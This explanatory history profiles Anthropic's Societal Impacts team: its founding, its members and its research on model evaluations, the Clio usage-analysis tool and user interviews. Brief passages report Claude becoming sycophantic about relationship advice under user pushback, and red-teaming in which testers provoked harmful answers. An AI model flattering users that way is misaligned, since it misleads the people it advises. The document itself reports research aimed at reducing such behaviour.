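# The history, members and leadership of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

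## How did the team begin?

The Societal Impacts team is a small research group at Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude family of AI models. Deep Ganguli, a computational neuroscientist by training, started the team and leads it. The team studies how AI affects people, "both individually and collectively", according to its web page, *Societal Impacts*. Anthropic describes it as a technical research team that works closely with the Policy team, which deals with governments and legislation, and the Safeguards team, which detects and limits misuse of Claude. The group had nine members, in a company of more than 2,000, in December 2025, when the reporter Hayden Field (2025) profiled it for *The Verge* in *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Three months later Anthropic placed it inside a new research body, the Anthropic Institute, under the co-founder Jack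 Clark.

Field's article is also the fullest account of how the team started. It is based largely on interviews with team members, and Anthropic's public relations staff accompanied Field throughout the office visit, so it mostly gives the team's own version of its early years.

Anthropic was founded at the beginning of 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said that its seven founders had moved over together from OpenAI, the lab that built the language model GPT-3. She and her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said they wanted to make a "focused research bet" by training large language models, doing safety research on them, and running an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind. Field writes that the founders left because they thought OpenAI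 was not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic was a research lab without a public product until it released Claude in March 2023.

### Ganguli at Stanford

Ganguli studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley and earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University. He then became the founding research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which opened in March 2019 so that humanists and social scientists could work alongside engineers.

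As advertised, the director's job at HAI was mostly to organise other people's research. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who had spent a year working with HAI's leadership, circulated the advertisement in 2019, before anyone had held the post. The director would report to the institute's two heads, be responsible for the whole research programme, manage a budget that started at several million dollars a year, and build ties between scholars across the university. The director would also oversee some affiliated projects, including the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the state of AI.

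Field begins the team's story on a night in May 2020, when Ganguli learned of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Lynch's article for HAI, *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (2021), explained that the model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. It could also do things that OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do, such as translate from English to French after seeing few examples or none. According to Field, Ganguli was worried because the paper's data gave no sign that the gains from larger models were slowing down. He imagined five more years of this, thought the social changes would be immeasurable, and decided that he had to get involved.

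That recollection came more than five years later, from someone who knew what had happened since. The record from 2020 shows a less sudden change of course. Ganguli stayed at Stanford for the rest of the year, and that autumn HAI held a meeting about GPT-3.

### The workshop of October 2020

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford's HAI and several other universities met to discuss the research questions that GPT-3 raised. They came from computer science, linguistics, philosophy, political science, communications and cyber policy, among other fields. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

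The full write-up, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), came out the following February. Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Miles Brundage of OpenAI wrote it with Jack Clark and Ganguli. Clark listed the AI Index as his affiliation and noted that he had done the work while at OpenAI. Ganguli listed both Stanford and the Index. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, Ganguli became the first member of its Societal Impacts team, and Tamkin was one of the team's early researchers. Because of the Chatham House Rule, readers can't tell which ideas in the write-up came from these three.

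The participants discussed what kind of system GPT-3 was and how it might affect society. According to Lynch's summary, which Tamkin and Ganguli contributed to, they agreed that GPT-3 was edging closer to general intelligence than most AI systems but disagreed about where it fell short. Some said it had no goals and no grasp of cause and effect. Others replied that it might not need to understand anything to perform well, and cited a man who had won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French. The subjects the team later studied came up in the discussion of effects on society.

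GPT-3's social impact was hard to forecast, mainly because nobody could list its uses and misuses. The model could summarise text, hold a conversation, search and write code, and participants expected users to find further abilities that its makers had not noticed.

Participants discussed how to reduce GPT-3's known racial, gender and religious biases. They considered filtering the training text, filtering the outputs, changing the training method and learning from human feedback, and agreed that none of these would be enough alone. They found it hard to define success, since appropriate language varies with context and culture. The technical problem of removing bias therefore raised the questions of which values a model should have and who should decide, and participants wanted several disciplines to work on these together.

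Participants were sceptical about the threat of automated disinformation. A model like GPT-3 could write misleading essays, tweets and news stories, but they asked whether it would be cheaper or more persuasive than hiring people. One recalled the similar alarm over Photoshop. Most wanted to compare the costs of automated and human propaganda before judging the threat. Participants were just as uncertain about the effect on jobs, and they distinguished between which jobs a language model could automate and which it should.

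The participants also thought the leading developers had the ability and responsibility to set norms, but only a short time to do so before others built similar models. Proposals included more resources for universities to build and evaluate their own models, a legal duty to disclose AI-generated media, and better tools for measuring harm.

Stanford HAI traced its Center for Research on Foundation Models, which began with more than 120 faculty and students, to the workshop's discussions in its *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022). The workshop's connection to the Societal Impacts team is looser and rests on shared people and shared questions. The team later published on economic effects, persuasion, elections and discrimination, all close to the workshop's themes. Many other researchers were asking about the same topics in 2020, so the overlap does not prove that the workshop set the team's agenda.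 Still, two of the team's first three researchers, Ganguli and Tamkin, had helped write down the workshop's questions.

### From Stanford to Anthropic

Clark and Ganguli had a second link through the AI Index. Clark was a founding member of the Index in 2017 and its co-chair from 2019 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index*. Ganguli oversaw the project as part of his job as HAI's research director. Both men, with eleven others, co-wrote *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), which gathered figures on hiring, investment, policy and technical progress. Clark was already a co-founder of Anthropic when he presented the report's findings at HAI on 31 March 2021 (Stanford HAI, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Jack Clark*, 2021).

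Ganguli was already a friend and recent co-author of Clark's when Clark set out to hire him. They had worked together on measuring AI's progress and on listing open questions about its effects. Clark had been OpenAI's policy director, and at Anthropic he led the Policy team. Field reports that he offered Ganguli the mission of ensuring that AI "interacts positively with people", in everything from personal exchanges to geopolitics. By 2025, Ganguli saw access to usage data and privileged information that he could not otherwise study as one of the attractions of working at Anthropic.

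The date of the move takes some piecing together. In the December 2025 profile Field writes that Ganguli had built the team over the past four years, and Ganguli himself speaks of "my whole four years". Both phrases point to 2021 without settling the month. Other records narrow it down:

- In February 2021 Ganguli signed the workshop report as a member of Stanford.
- On 2 June 2021 HAI advertised for a new head of research, in Stanford HAI's *Director of Research Programs* (2021), using much of the wording of the 2019 notice.
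- The staff list in HAI's annual report for 2020–21, which the institute completed after September 2021, has Vanessa Parli as interim director of research and no Ganguli.
- In December 2021 Anthropic published a paper to which he had contributed experiments.

The job advertisement is only indirect evidence, since an employer can advertise a post well before its holder leaves. But the experiments in the December paper must have taken some time, so the two together make the middle of 2021 the most likely date.

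### One and a half people

Ganguli's first documented work at Anthropic was part of a company-wide project. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested simple ways of making a language model helpful, honest and harmless. According to the paper's contribution notes, Ganguli proposed, ran and analysed the experiments on toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful output. He also ran some of the tests for an "alignment tax", the loss of ability that may result from training a model to behave well. He and several colleagues wrote most of the paper's alignment evaluations, and he was one of six people who wrote the text. At this stage, then, he was working much as Anthropic's other researchers did, with a particular interest in harms.

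By early 2022 the company's leaders were treating societal impacts as a separate research area. In the Future of Life Institute interview, published on 4 March that year, Daniela Amodei listed it alongside interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), alignment and scaling laws. She defined it as research on the short- and medium-term effects of language models on society.

Dario Amodei explained the team's direction through a forthcoming paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Generative Models*. He gave the example that hundreds of users might talk to a model for days before anyone asked it about cricket, and until then its makers would not know whether it had learned a lot about the game, nothing, or a set of falsehoods. Cricket is harmless, but the same holds for neo-Nazi views and a thousand other topics nobody has tried yet. This is close to the worry raised at the workshop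 about uses that nobody could list.

Amodei added that models improve smoothly and predictably as they grow, which gives companies a financial reason to build larger ones, but their specific behaviour stays hard to predict. He called that combination "a little disquieting" and argued that it supported policy intervention. He described the paper as typical of how Anthropic wanted to approach policy, by starting from a technical finding and working out what it means for governments and the field. He said later work would look at how to classify these problems and how to filter or prevent them in practice.

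In early 2022, when Anthropic employed about 35 people, Daniela Amodei put the Policy team at "1.5 people" and the societal impacts team at 1.5 as well. Her description implies that the two teams shared a person. Field describes the societal impacts team at its launch as Ganguli's "one-man operation", and that was still nearly accurate. The shared position also fits the team's origin, since the head of policy recruited for it.

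Amodei said the team was working on evaluations, which are tests that score a model's answers. In her view, the AI field had no common language for which outputs to measure and could not set safety standards without one. She also gave an example of how much the results depend on who does the testing. When Anthropic's own scientists tried to provoke bad behaviour, they asked the model how it would take over the world, as if in a board game. Contractors asked it which poison to use on a neighbour's dog. Both kinds of question exposed outputs the company wanted to prevent, though the questions had almost nothing in common.

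Ganguli was the team's only member until February 2023, when he made his first hire, the research scientist Esin Durmus. Anthropic launched Claude the next month, and people began to use it in ways that, according to Field, the team could not gauge.

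## Who has worked on the team, and how does Ganguli lead it?

During a public-input project that began in spring 2023, the team had three members: Ganguli, Durmus and Alex Tamkin. It had grown to nine by December 2025, and no later headcount appears to be public. Field's article names seven people who were on the team or had just left it, so it leaves out at least two of the nine.

### The first three

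Durmus came from academic research on language. Her own page lists an undergraduate degree from Koç University in Turkey, a doctorate in computer science from Cornell, and almost two years as a postdoc in Stanford's natural language processing group. Much of her earlier work was on checking whether a machine-written summary is faithful to its source. She also co-wrote papers on stereotypes in text and image generators, one of which won a social impact award at a 2023 conference. Field adds that she had always been interested in how people try to sway each other's opinions online.

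She continued to pursue these interests at Anthropic, where she was first author of studies on whose opinions a language model reflects and how persuasive it can be. According to her page, she also works with the Policy and Safeguards teams to build tests for election integrity, political bias and misinformation.

Tamkin had belonged to the same Stanford group while completing a doctorate in machine learning, and already knew Ganguli from the 2020 workshop report. Tamkin's site lists three recent projects that Tamkin started or co-led. Clio groups Claude conversations into topics and reports totals without showing researchers individual chats. The Economic Index is a recurring report on the work tasks people use Claude for. Artifacts is an interface for working with Claude, so it is more a product feature than a study. Tamkin was also first author of a paper on discrimination in decisions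 made by language models.

Tamkin is the only named member known to have left. According to a note in Field's article, Tamkin had moved to Anthropic's alignment team to look for new ways to understand the company's models and make them safer for users. The move may have been only a modest change of subject, since Tamkin had already co-written several papers on what happens inside language models, two of them with large groups of Anthropic colleagues.

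### Later recruits

Saffron Huang first worked with the team from outside. She graduated from Harvard in 2020, having studied applied mathematics with a secondary field in government. In Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*, she said a student trip to Peru to study illegal mining convinced her that technical fixes achieve little without political will. She then worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and in September 2022 co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that tries to give the public more say over AI.

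In March 2023 Huang and her co-founder approached Anthropic about working together. Huang told Field that, as she recalled, the team had three members at the time. Their collaboration led to the public-input project, in which about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans could deliberate on rules for a chatbot.

Huang also belonged to the founding team of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and helped start a Societal Impacts team there, according to her website. She joined Anthropic's team of the same name in 2024. Since then she has been first author of a study of the values Claude expresses in conversation. She was also first author of *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Huang, Carter and colleagues, 2026), which reports on interviews that a version of Claude held with 80,508 users.

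Kunal Handa joined the team through a cold email. Field writes that he was a graduate student studying how babies learn concepts when he noticed that Tamkin, at Anthropic, was trying to answer similar questions about computers. The order of events was probably more complicated. Handa's publication list includes a 2023 conference paper on how people and language models handle ambiguous tasks, with Tamkin as equal co-author. His page at OATML, an Oxford machine-learning group, places that work before the research master's degree he began there in 2023. So either he wrote to Tamkin earlier than Field implies, perhaps while studying linguistics and computer science at Brown University, or the email was not their first contact. At Anthropic he was joint first author of the first Economic Index paper and of a report on how university students use Claude.

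Miles McCain's background was in security and privacy. According to Brown Institute's *Miles McCain*, a profile from his undergraduate years at Stanford, he was building Atlos, an open-source platform for investigating images and video. He had also worked on trust and safety at the Stanford Internet Observatory, on privacy engineering at Apple, and on election security at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. This experience prepared him well for work on Clio, a tool meant to study private conversations without exposing them. Field credits McCain with building Clio, and he and Tamkin share first authorship of the paper on it. He also studies how people use Claude for emotional support and companionship, and works on limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too readily.

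Michael Stern is the least documented of the seven. Field describes him as a researcher on AI's economic impact who had always struggled to fit into a single role. On this team he could combine his interests in safety, society and security with engineering and policy work. He called his colleagues a "lovely mix of misfits". Field doesn't mention his education or earlier jobs.

### Members and co-authors

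A longer roster built from the team's papers would be wrong, because the papers also have authors from outside the team. Huang's site credits the Clio paper to the "Anthropic Societal Impacts Team", but the paper has 21 authors, including Jack Clark, who then led the Policy team, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Dario Amodei is an author of the first Economic Index paper. Appel is a joint first author of the Index's September 2025 report, but her personal page lists her post as a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford.

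The problem also affects people who have left the team. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) lists Tamkin among its 24 authors, though it came out almost five months after Field reported that Tamkin had moved to alignment. The first author, Judy Hanwen Shen, may well be a newer member of the team, but the author list doesn't show where each person works.

A dated statement from the person or from Anthropic is better evidence than an author list, though it can become outdated. In November 2026 Anthropic's research pages listed Economics as a separate team. Handa and Stern both worked on economic questions in 2025, so they could have changed teams since then without changing subject. For each person's post, the table uses the latest direct statement and not author lists.

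| Person | Joined | Latest dated statement of post |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Ganguli | 2021, probably mid-year | Leads the team (Ganguli's own page, April 2026) |
| Esin Durmus | February 2023 | Research scientist on the team (Field, December 2025) |
| Alex Tamkin | By the 2023 public-input project | On the alignment team (Field, December 2025) |
| Saffron Huang | 2024 | Research scientist on the team (Huang's own site, June 2026) |
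| Miles McCain | Date not public; co-wrote the 2024 Clio paper | Research engineer on the team (Field, December 2025) |
| Kunal Handa | Date not public; co-wrote the 2024 Clio paper | Researcher on the team (Field, December 2025) |
| Michael Stern | Date not public; co-wrote the 2024 Clio paper | Researcher on the team (Field, December 2025) |

Ganguli very probably still leads the team in late 2026, but the latest direct evidence is his own page from April. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) shows that the team was active in August, and no report of a successor has appeared. Machine-learning papers often list the senior researcher last, and on the team's papers that is usually Ganguli. Durmus is listed last on the April study on personal guidance, but this may only mean that Durmus supervised it.

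### "Team science"

Ganguli calls his approach "team science", meaning people with different training and perspectives work on the same problem. He told Field that universities can instead have people with the same training work on many different problems. At Stanford, he sometimes struggled to get researchers to do team science.

Ganguli assembled a team whose members have worked on neuroscience, linguistics, election security and public participation, but most of those whose training is on record studied computing or engineering. Five of the seven named members, counting Ganguli, had studied or worked at Stanford. None of the seven is known to have trained mainly as a social scientist, though the unnamed members might have. Ganguli seems aware of the gap in methods. He told Field that he wanted the team to do more social science, for example by combining its data analysis with surveys and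 interviews.

His hiring also changed over time. He and his first two colleagues had doctorates, whereas Huang and Handa, according to Ganguli, chose his team over graduate school at MIT. When he asked what they wanted to accomplish in a doctorate, they described work his team was already doing. He replied that at Anthropic they could do the same research with engineers, designers and product managers, while in academia they would be "lone wolf-ing it". Huang had some basis for comparison, since she had described DeepMind in her Harvard profile as "kind of like academia, but with product managers".

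Their main worry was that a university might give them more freedom to publish findings that made AI companies look bad. Ganguli answered that, in his experience so far, the team could publish such findings even when they revealed something Anthropic needed to fix. His answer sounded honest but was limited, because he was trying to hire them and was describing past practice rather than offering a guarantee.

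The pitch worked on McCain too, who said he was not "an academic flight risk" and had never seriously considered that path. Pay presumably helps. Field notes that salaries in the industry are often hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, with stock options that may be worth millions. But Durmus said that a healthy culture and a good purpose mattered more to her than "a lot of money".

Team members have a good deal of say over what they study. According to Field, projects rarely come from the top of the company, and the team often decides what to do next based on what it finds in its data. One drawback is that colleagues elsewhere in the company don't always know what the team is doing. For example, Dario Amodei once suggested that the team study AI's economic effects when it was already discussing how to do so.

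The team's members come to the office five days a week, and Huang often has a working breakfast with Ganguli and others. Field thought that spending so much time together made them comfortable disagreeing. When they are unsure what some data means, they talk about the "cone of uncertainty", and McCain helped install a real traffic cone with googly eyes in the office.

The team also depends on other groups. Durmus called it one of the most collaborative teams in the company and singled out its work with the safeguards, alignment and policy teams. McCain said the trust and safety staff sit a couple of rows of desks away, and his team can send them concerns through a shared Slack channel.

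### Workload and influence

Most of the members Field interviewed said they had too little time and too few resources. They had many more ideas than they could pursue, and with such a broad remit they sometimes took on too much. Tamkin complained about the extra coordination needed when you are "10 times the size as you were two years ago". The team had only about tripled since 2023, so Tamkin probably meant Anthropic as a whole. Publishing a polished report could mean talking to a dozen people, fixing twenty errors and working some late nights.

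Members made these complaints with Anthropic's public relations staff present. That makes the complaints more credible, since members had little reason to exaggerate in that setting, but they may also have held back harsher ones.

Ganguli said in 2025 that he wanted to expand the team soon. It is unclear whether he has, and the team's workload has not shrunk. In 2026 the team ran a pilot that let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude usage data. Team members helped each group rework its questions, and Anthropic staff checked every topic description by hand before sharing it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* called the pilot slow by an AI lab's usual standards and "resource intensive to run", and said both problems would make the pilot hard to expand.

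The other common complaint was that Anthropic made too little use of the team's research. Most members wanted the company to use more of it to improve its models and in products such as the Claude chatbot and Claude Code, its programming tool. Ganguli often discussed how to do this in his monthly meetings with Kaplan.

This has changed somewhat since. For the April 2026 study of personal guidance, the researchers examined how pushback from users led Claude to become too agreeable about their relationships. They used those patterns to build training scenarios for two new models. In tests on relationship advice, one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. The researchers cautioned that they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from their scenarios, because much else changes between models. By November 2026 the team's web page listed improving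 Anthropic's models and products as one of its two main lines of work, alongside measuring AI's effects on people.

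## Why did the work move from testing models to studying how people use them?

Before Claude's release, the team had no users to study, so Ganguli and his colleagues could only question models and guess from the answers what might happen once people had access to them. People then began using Claude for far more than anyone had thought to test, but the team did not publish a method for observing that use until December 2024. Since late 2025 it has also interviewed people, because chat records don't show what happens after a conversation ends.

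### Testing models, 2022 to early 2024

The reason for testing comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), the paper Dario Amodei had previewed in his podcast interview. It supported his point that models improve smoothly overall while particular abilities can appear suddenly. In OpenAI's results for GPT-3, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and his co-authors compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day.

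The ability to add is harmless, but a harmful ability could appear just as abruptly, so tests on a small model are a poor guide to a large one. The paper also gave a real example of the problem Amodei had illustrated with cricket. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found ways to make it discuss any topic. This was a good reason to test every new model, but it also implied that testing would always miss something, since nobody could write down all the questions in advance.

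Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement of the company's research plans, put this work under the heading "Societal impacts and evaluations". The examples were all studies of models: the predictability paper, attempts to provoke offensive output, and a study finding that models could reduce bias when instructed to. But the same section also mentioned projects to predict how people might use AI systems and to study the economic effects. The company was therefore interested in how people use AI well before it had a tool for studying it.

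Durmus's first paper at Anthropic, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), measured whose opinions a chatbot's answers resemble. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys. For each question, they compared the probability that an Anthropic model gave each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen that option. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, averaged over the questions. A score of 1 would mean that the model's answers matched the country's exactly.

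The model's answers were closest to public opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were also much more certain than people's. For example, it gave a probability of 1.35% to the answer that a strong economy mattered more than a good democracy, which 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose.

Durmus and her colleagues then asked the model to answer as someone from a particular country would. This moved its answers towards opinion in that country, but sometimes they were closer to a stereotype. Answering as a Russian, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time, while only about 31% of Russians had said so. When they asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers still weren't closest to those of people who speak these languages. They studied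 only one model, and acknowledged that a national average hides a lot of disagreement within a country.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Claude 2.0's decisions about people varied with their age, gender and race. The researchers had a language model draft situations in which someone might ask an AI for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 70, in all of which "yes" was the favorable answer for the person. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they measured how likely Claude 2.0 was to answer yes, using a 60-year-old white man as the baseline.

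Without any correction, Claude 2.0 was more likely to decide in favor of women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to decide in favor of people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt included only a name suggesting these traits. Adding a note that discrimination was illegal, or that the model should ignore the demographic details, removed most of the difference. The model's decisions after these changes still closely tracked its original ones, with a correlation of about 0.92.

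Tamkin and colleagues said openly that they had made up these cases. They called studying real decisions in real applications the gold standard, but such studies are expensive, raise privacy problems and can't cover uses that don't exist yet. Made-up cases let them examine 70 kinds of decision at once, including some that nobody had yet used a model to make. But they could not learn from these cases whether anyone was asking Claude to make such decisions.

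Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles that the model uses to choose between possible answers. The public-input project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), tested what would happen if the public wrote it. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, an online discussion tool, and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

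The researchers sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. They used this rule instead of a simple majority, so a large group couldn't impose a principle that a smaller one rejected.

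They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. About half of the ideas in the public's version were also in Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules did as well as the other on language and maths tests and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so they could show only that the differences in behaviour were consistent with the differences in the rules. According to Field, Anthropic made some changes to its own constitution after comparing the two.

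Anthropic has long since replaced all the models in these studies, and their scores are no guide to how Claude behaves now.

### Observing use with Clio

By 2024 Anthropic had plenty of data on what people did with Claude, but no acceptable way to look at it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) lists several obstacles. Users tell chatbots private things about themselves and their businesses. Reviewing chats is repetitive work and can be distressing. Companies have competitive reasons not to publish usage data, and there were millions of messages a day, too many for any team of people to read. Ganguli told Field that you could have "a ton of insight by having no privacy", or a ton of privacy and no insight. The team consulted Anthropic's engineers and outside civil society organisations before settling on a compromise.

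The compromise was to have Claude do the reading. Clio works in stages:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out anything private. Clio also records simple facts, such as how many turns the conversation had.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
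3. Clio throws out any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. Claude reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again leaving out private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader and narrower categories, which researchers can browse on a map along with the totals.

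In this way a researcher can learn, without opening any conversations, that more than 10% of a million were about developing web and mobile apps. This was the largest category in the first published results. The same sample included groups of conversations about interpreting dreams and running games of Dungeons & Dragons.

Clio's designers defined private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15. When they audited a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. To check accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

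Good results on the company's own tests don't guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues explained that formal mathematical protections are hard to apply to a tool that writes free text, so they used several imperfect layers and measured what private information got through. Others have since looked for weaknesses, including in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries of this kind. Anthropic also leaves out two of the protections, the minimum group size and the final check, when it uses Clio to look for misuse. In those runs, a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts.

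Clio also has limits that better engineering won't remove. It can't tell why someone asked for something, and because it reports only patterns across many conversations, it can miss a single very dangerous one. It covers only Claude, whose users may not resemble those of other chatbots. The team's published studies also left out business customers until September 2025, when its first analysis of how companies use Claude came out. Above all, Clio can't show what people do with Claude's answers.

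Even so, Clio made much larger studies possible. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first Economic Index paper, analysed more than four million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 and matched them to a US government database of nearly 20,000 job tasks. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of queries. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. The researchers classed 57% of use as augmentation, where the person learns from Claude or works through a task with it, and 43% as automation, where Claude does the task with little human involvement.

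The figures, including the 36%, show which kinds of work people bring to Claude, but not how many people in those jobs use it. A task counted once it had come up in 15 conversations from five accounts, and Clio couldn't identify who was asking. As Handa and colleagues noted, a question about diet counted towards the work of dietitians even if it came from someone planning their own meals. They added that they couldn't see how people used Claude's output.

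A second study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), returned to the subject of Durmus's 2023 paper but used real conversations instead of survey questions. It sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgement than fact. Claude then labelled the values in each answer. For instance, if a user complained that their role at work didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

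This produced 3,307 different values. The most common, helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations) and professionalism (22.9%), were unsurprising for an assistant. Others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when the user seemed to want something against Anthropic's rules.

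Huang and colleagues argued that standard tests of a model's values borrow their categories from research on people, which may not be the right categories for an AI system. Their method avoids that problem, but it could miss values that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to overlook, because that model produced 91% of the conversations and also labelled the values.

### Asking people directly

Usage studies did not show what people did after a chat. McCain told Field that researchers therefore had to "sort of guess" at the effect on society, which made some of the most important questions hard to study.

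The team's first large interview study came out two days after Field's profile. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a version of Claude that drafts an interview plan for researchers to edit, interviews people for 10 to 15 minutes, and helps analyse the transcripts. Handa led the project and tested the tool on 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. In the general group, 86% said that AI saved them time. The interviews also produced information that chat logs would rarely contain. In that group, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker didn't mention using it when a colleague said they hated AI.

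The interviews didn't match the usage data very well. In the interviews, 65% of people described their use of AI as mainly augmentation, while the latest figures from Claude conversations at the time were 47% augmentation and 49% automation. Anthropic suggested several explanations, including that people rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, that they see their use as more collaborative than it is, or that the two groups of users were different. The figures also measure different things, a share of people and a share of tasks, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone misdescribed their work.

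Huang's much larger round of interviews, with 80,508 users, took place in the same month. Over one week, people in 159 countries spoke to the interviewer, in 70 languages, about their hopes and fears for AI, and Claude sorted their answers into categories. The largest group, 18.8%, most wanted help doing better work. When the interviewer asked why productivity mattered to them, many people who had brought it up said they wanted more time with their families. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%). About 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted.

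Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted, and The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* called that claim plausible. The results may still be skewed, because the participants were active Claude users who had chosen to take part, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Huang and colleagues acknowledged both problems. The day after publication, they also corrected their article's statement that 67% of people view AI positively to say that 67% of interviewees did. They planned a follow-up on whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time, which would come closer to measuring an effect than a single interview can.

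Studies of usage data continued alongside the interviews, and in 2026 they covered new kinds of use. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions for a user. The data came from Claude Code and from the interface other companies use to build on Claude. The researchers wanted to know how much people let agents do on their own, whether this changes with experience, and whether the agents' actions are risky. Because records of agents include actions as well as words, they can show somewhat more of what follows from a request than an ordinary chat does.

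The April 2026 study of personal guidance examined the advice people seek about their own lives. A few months earlier, Ganguli had told Field that most of the team's research so far had covered things that are easy to measure, such as economic effects, and that emotional uses of Claude would be a priority for the next six months.

The outside researchers in the 2026 pilot received only aggregate data, so they could see what people used Claude for but not what happened afterwards. The team's own usage studies had the same limit.

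### A new description, and more tests

Anthropic has changed how it describes the team to fit this newer work. In July 2026 the company's overview page, *Research*, still emphasized the team's ties to the Policy and Safeguards teams and its research on "how AI is used in the real world". By November the team's own page focused on Claude's effect on how people think, work and relate to one another, and on improving Claude. It didn't mention the other two teams. The new wording is weak evidence that the team's daily work changed, especially since the team had already been studying effects on people for some time.

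The team never stopped testing models. The November page also lists "new evaluations" among the results of the team's research, and the Clio paper called testing before release crucial and presented the tool as a complement to it. McCain told Field that in late 2024 the team built the infrastructure to test how people could misuse Claude in elections. The team ran these tests periodically, and Anthropic's safety staff used the results to decide what to work on first.

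Researchers can now draw test questions from real conversations. In 2023, Tamkin and his co-authors had to use a language model to generate decisions people might hand over to an AI. For the 2026 work on personal guidance, researchers could start from the ways users had pushed back against Claude's advice.

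## Whom does the team answer to, and how freely can it publish?

The team chose most of this research itself. Before 2026 Ganguli was its main link to Anthropic's leadership, and the link was fairly loose. He met Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, one-on-one every month, and the team occasionally presented results to executives. According to Field, Ganguli did not talk regularly with Dario Amodei.

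Ganguli's formal manager in those years does not appear to be on public record. Field doesn't name one, and neither does Anthropic in its 2026 announcements. The monthly meetings are consistent with Ganguli reporting to Kaplan, but they are weak evidence, since a team leader can meet an executive every month without working under them.

The start of the economic research shows how little direction the team received from above. Ganguli says that Amodei, the chief executive, sent him a Slack message suggesting the subject, which the team was already discussing, and the work became the Economic Index. Amodei probably left the team alone and also didn't know what it was working on, but he wasn't trying to steer it away from a sensitive subject.

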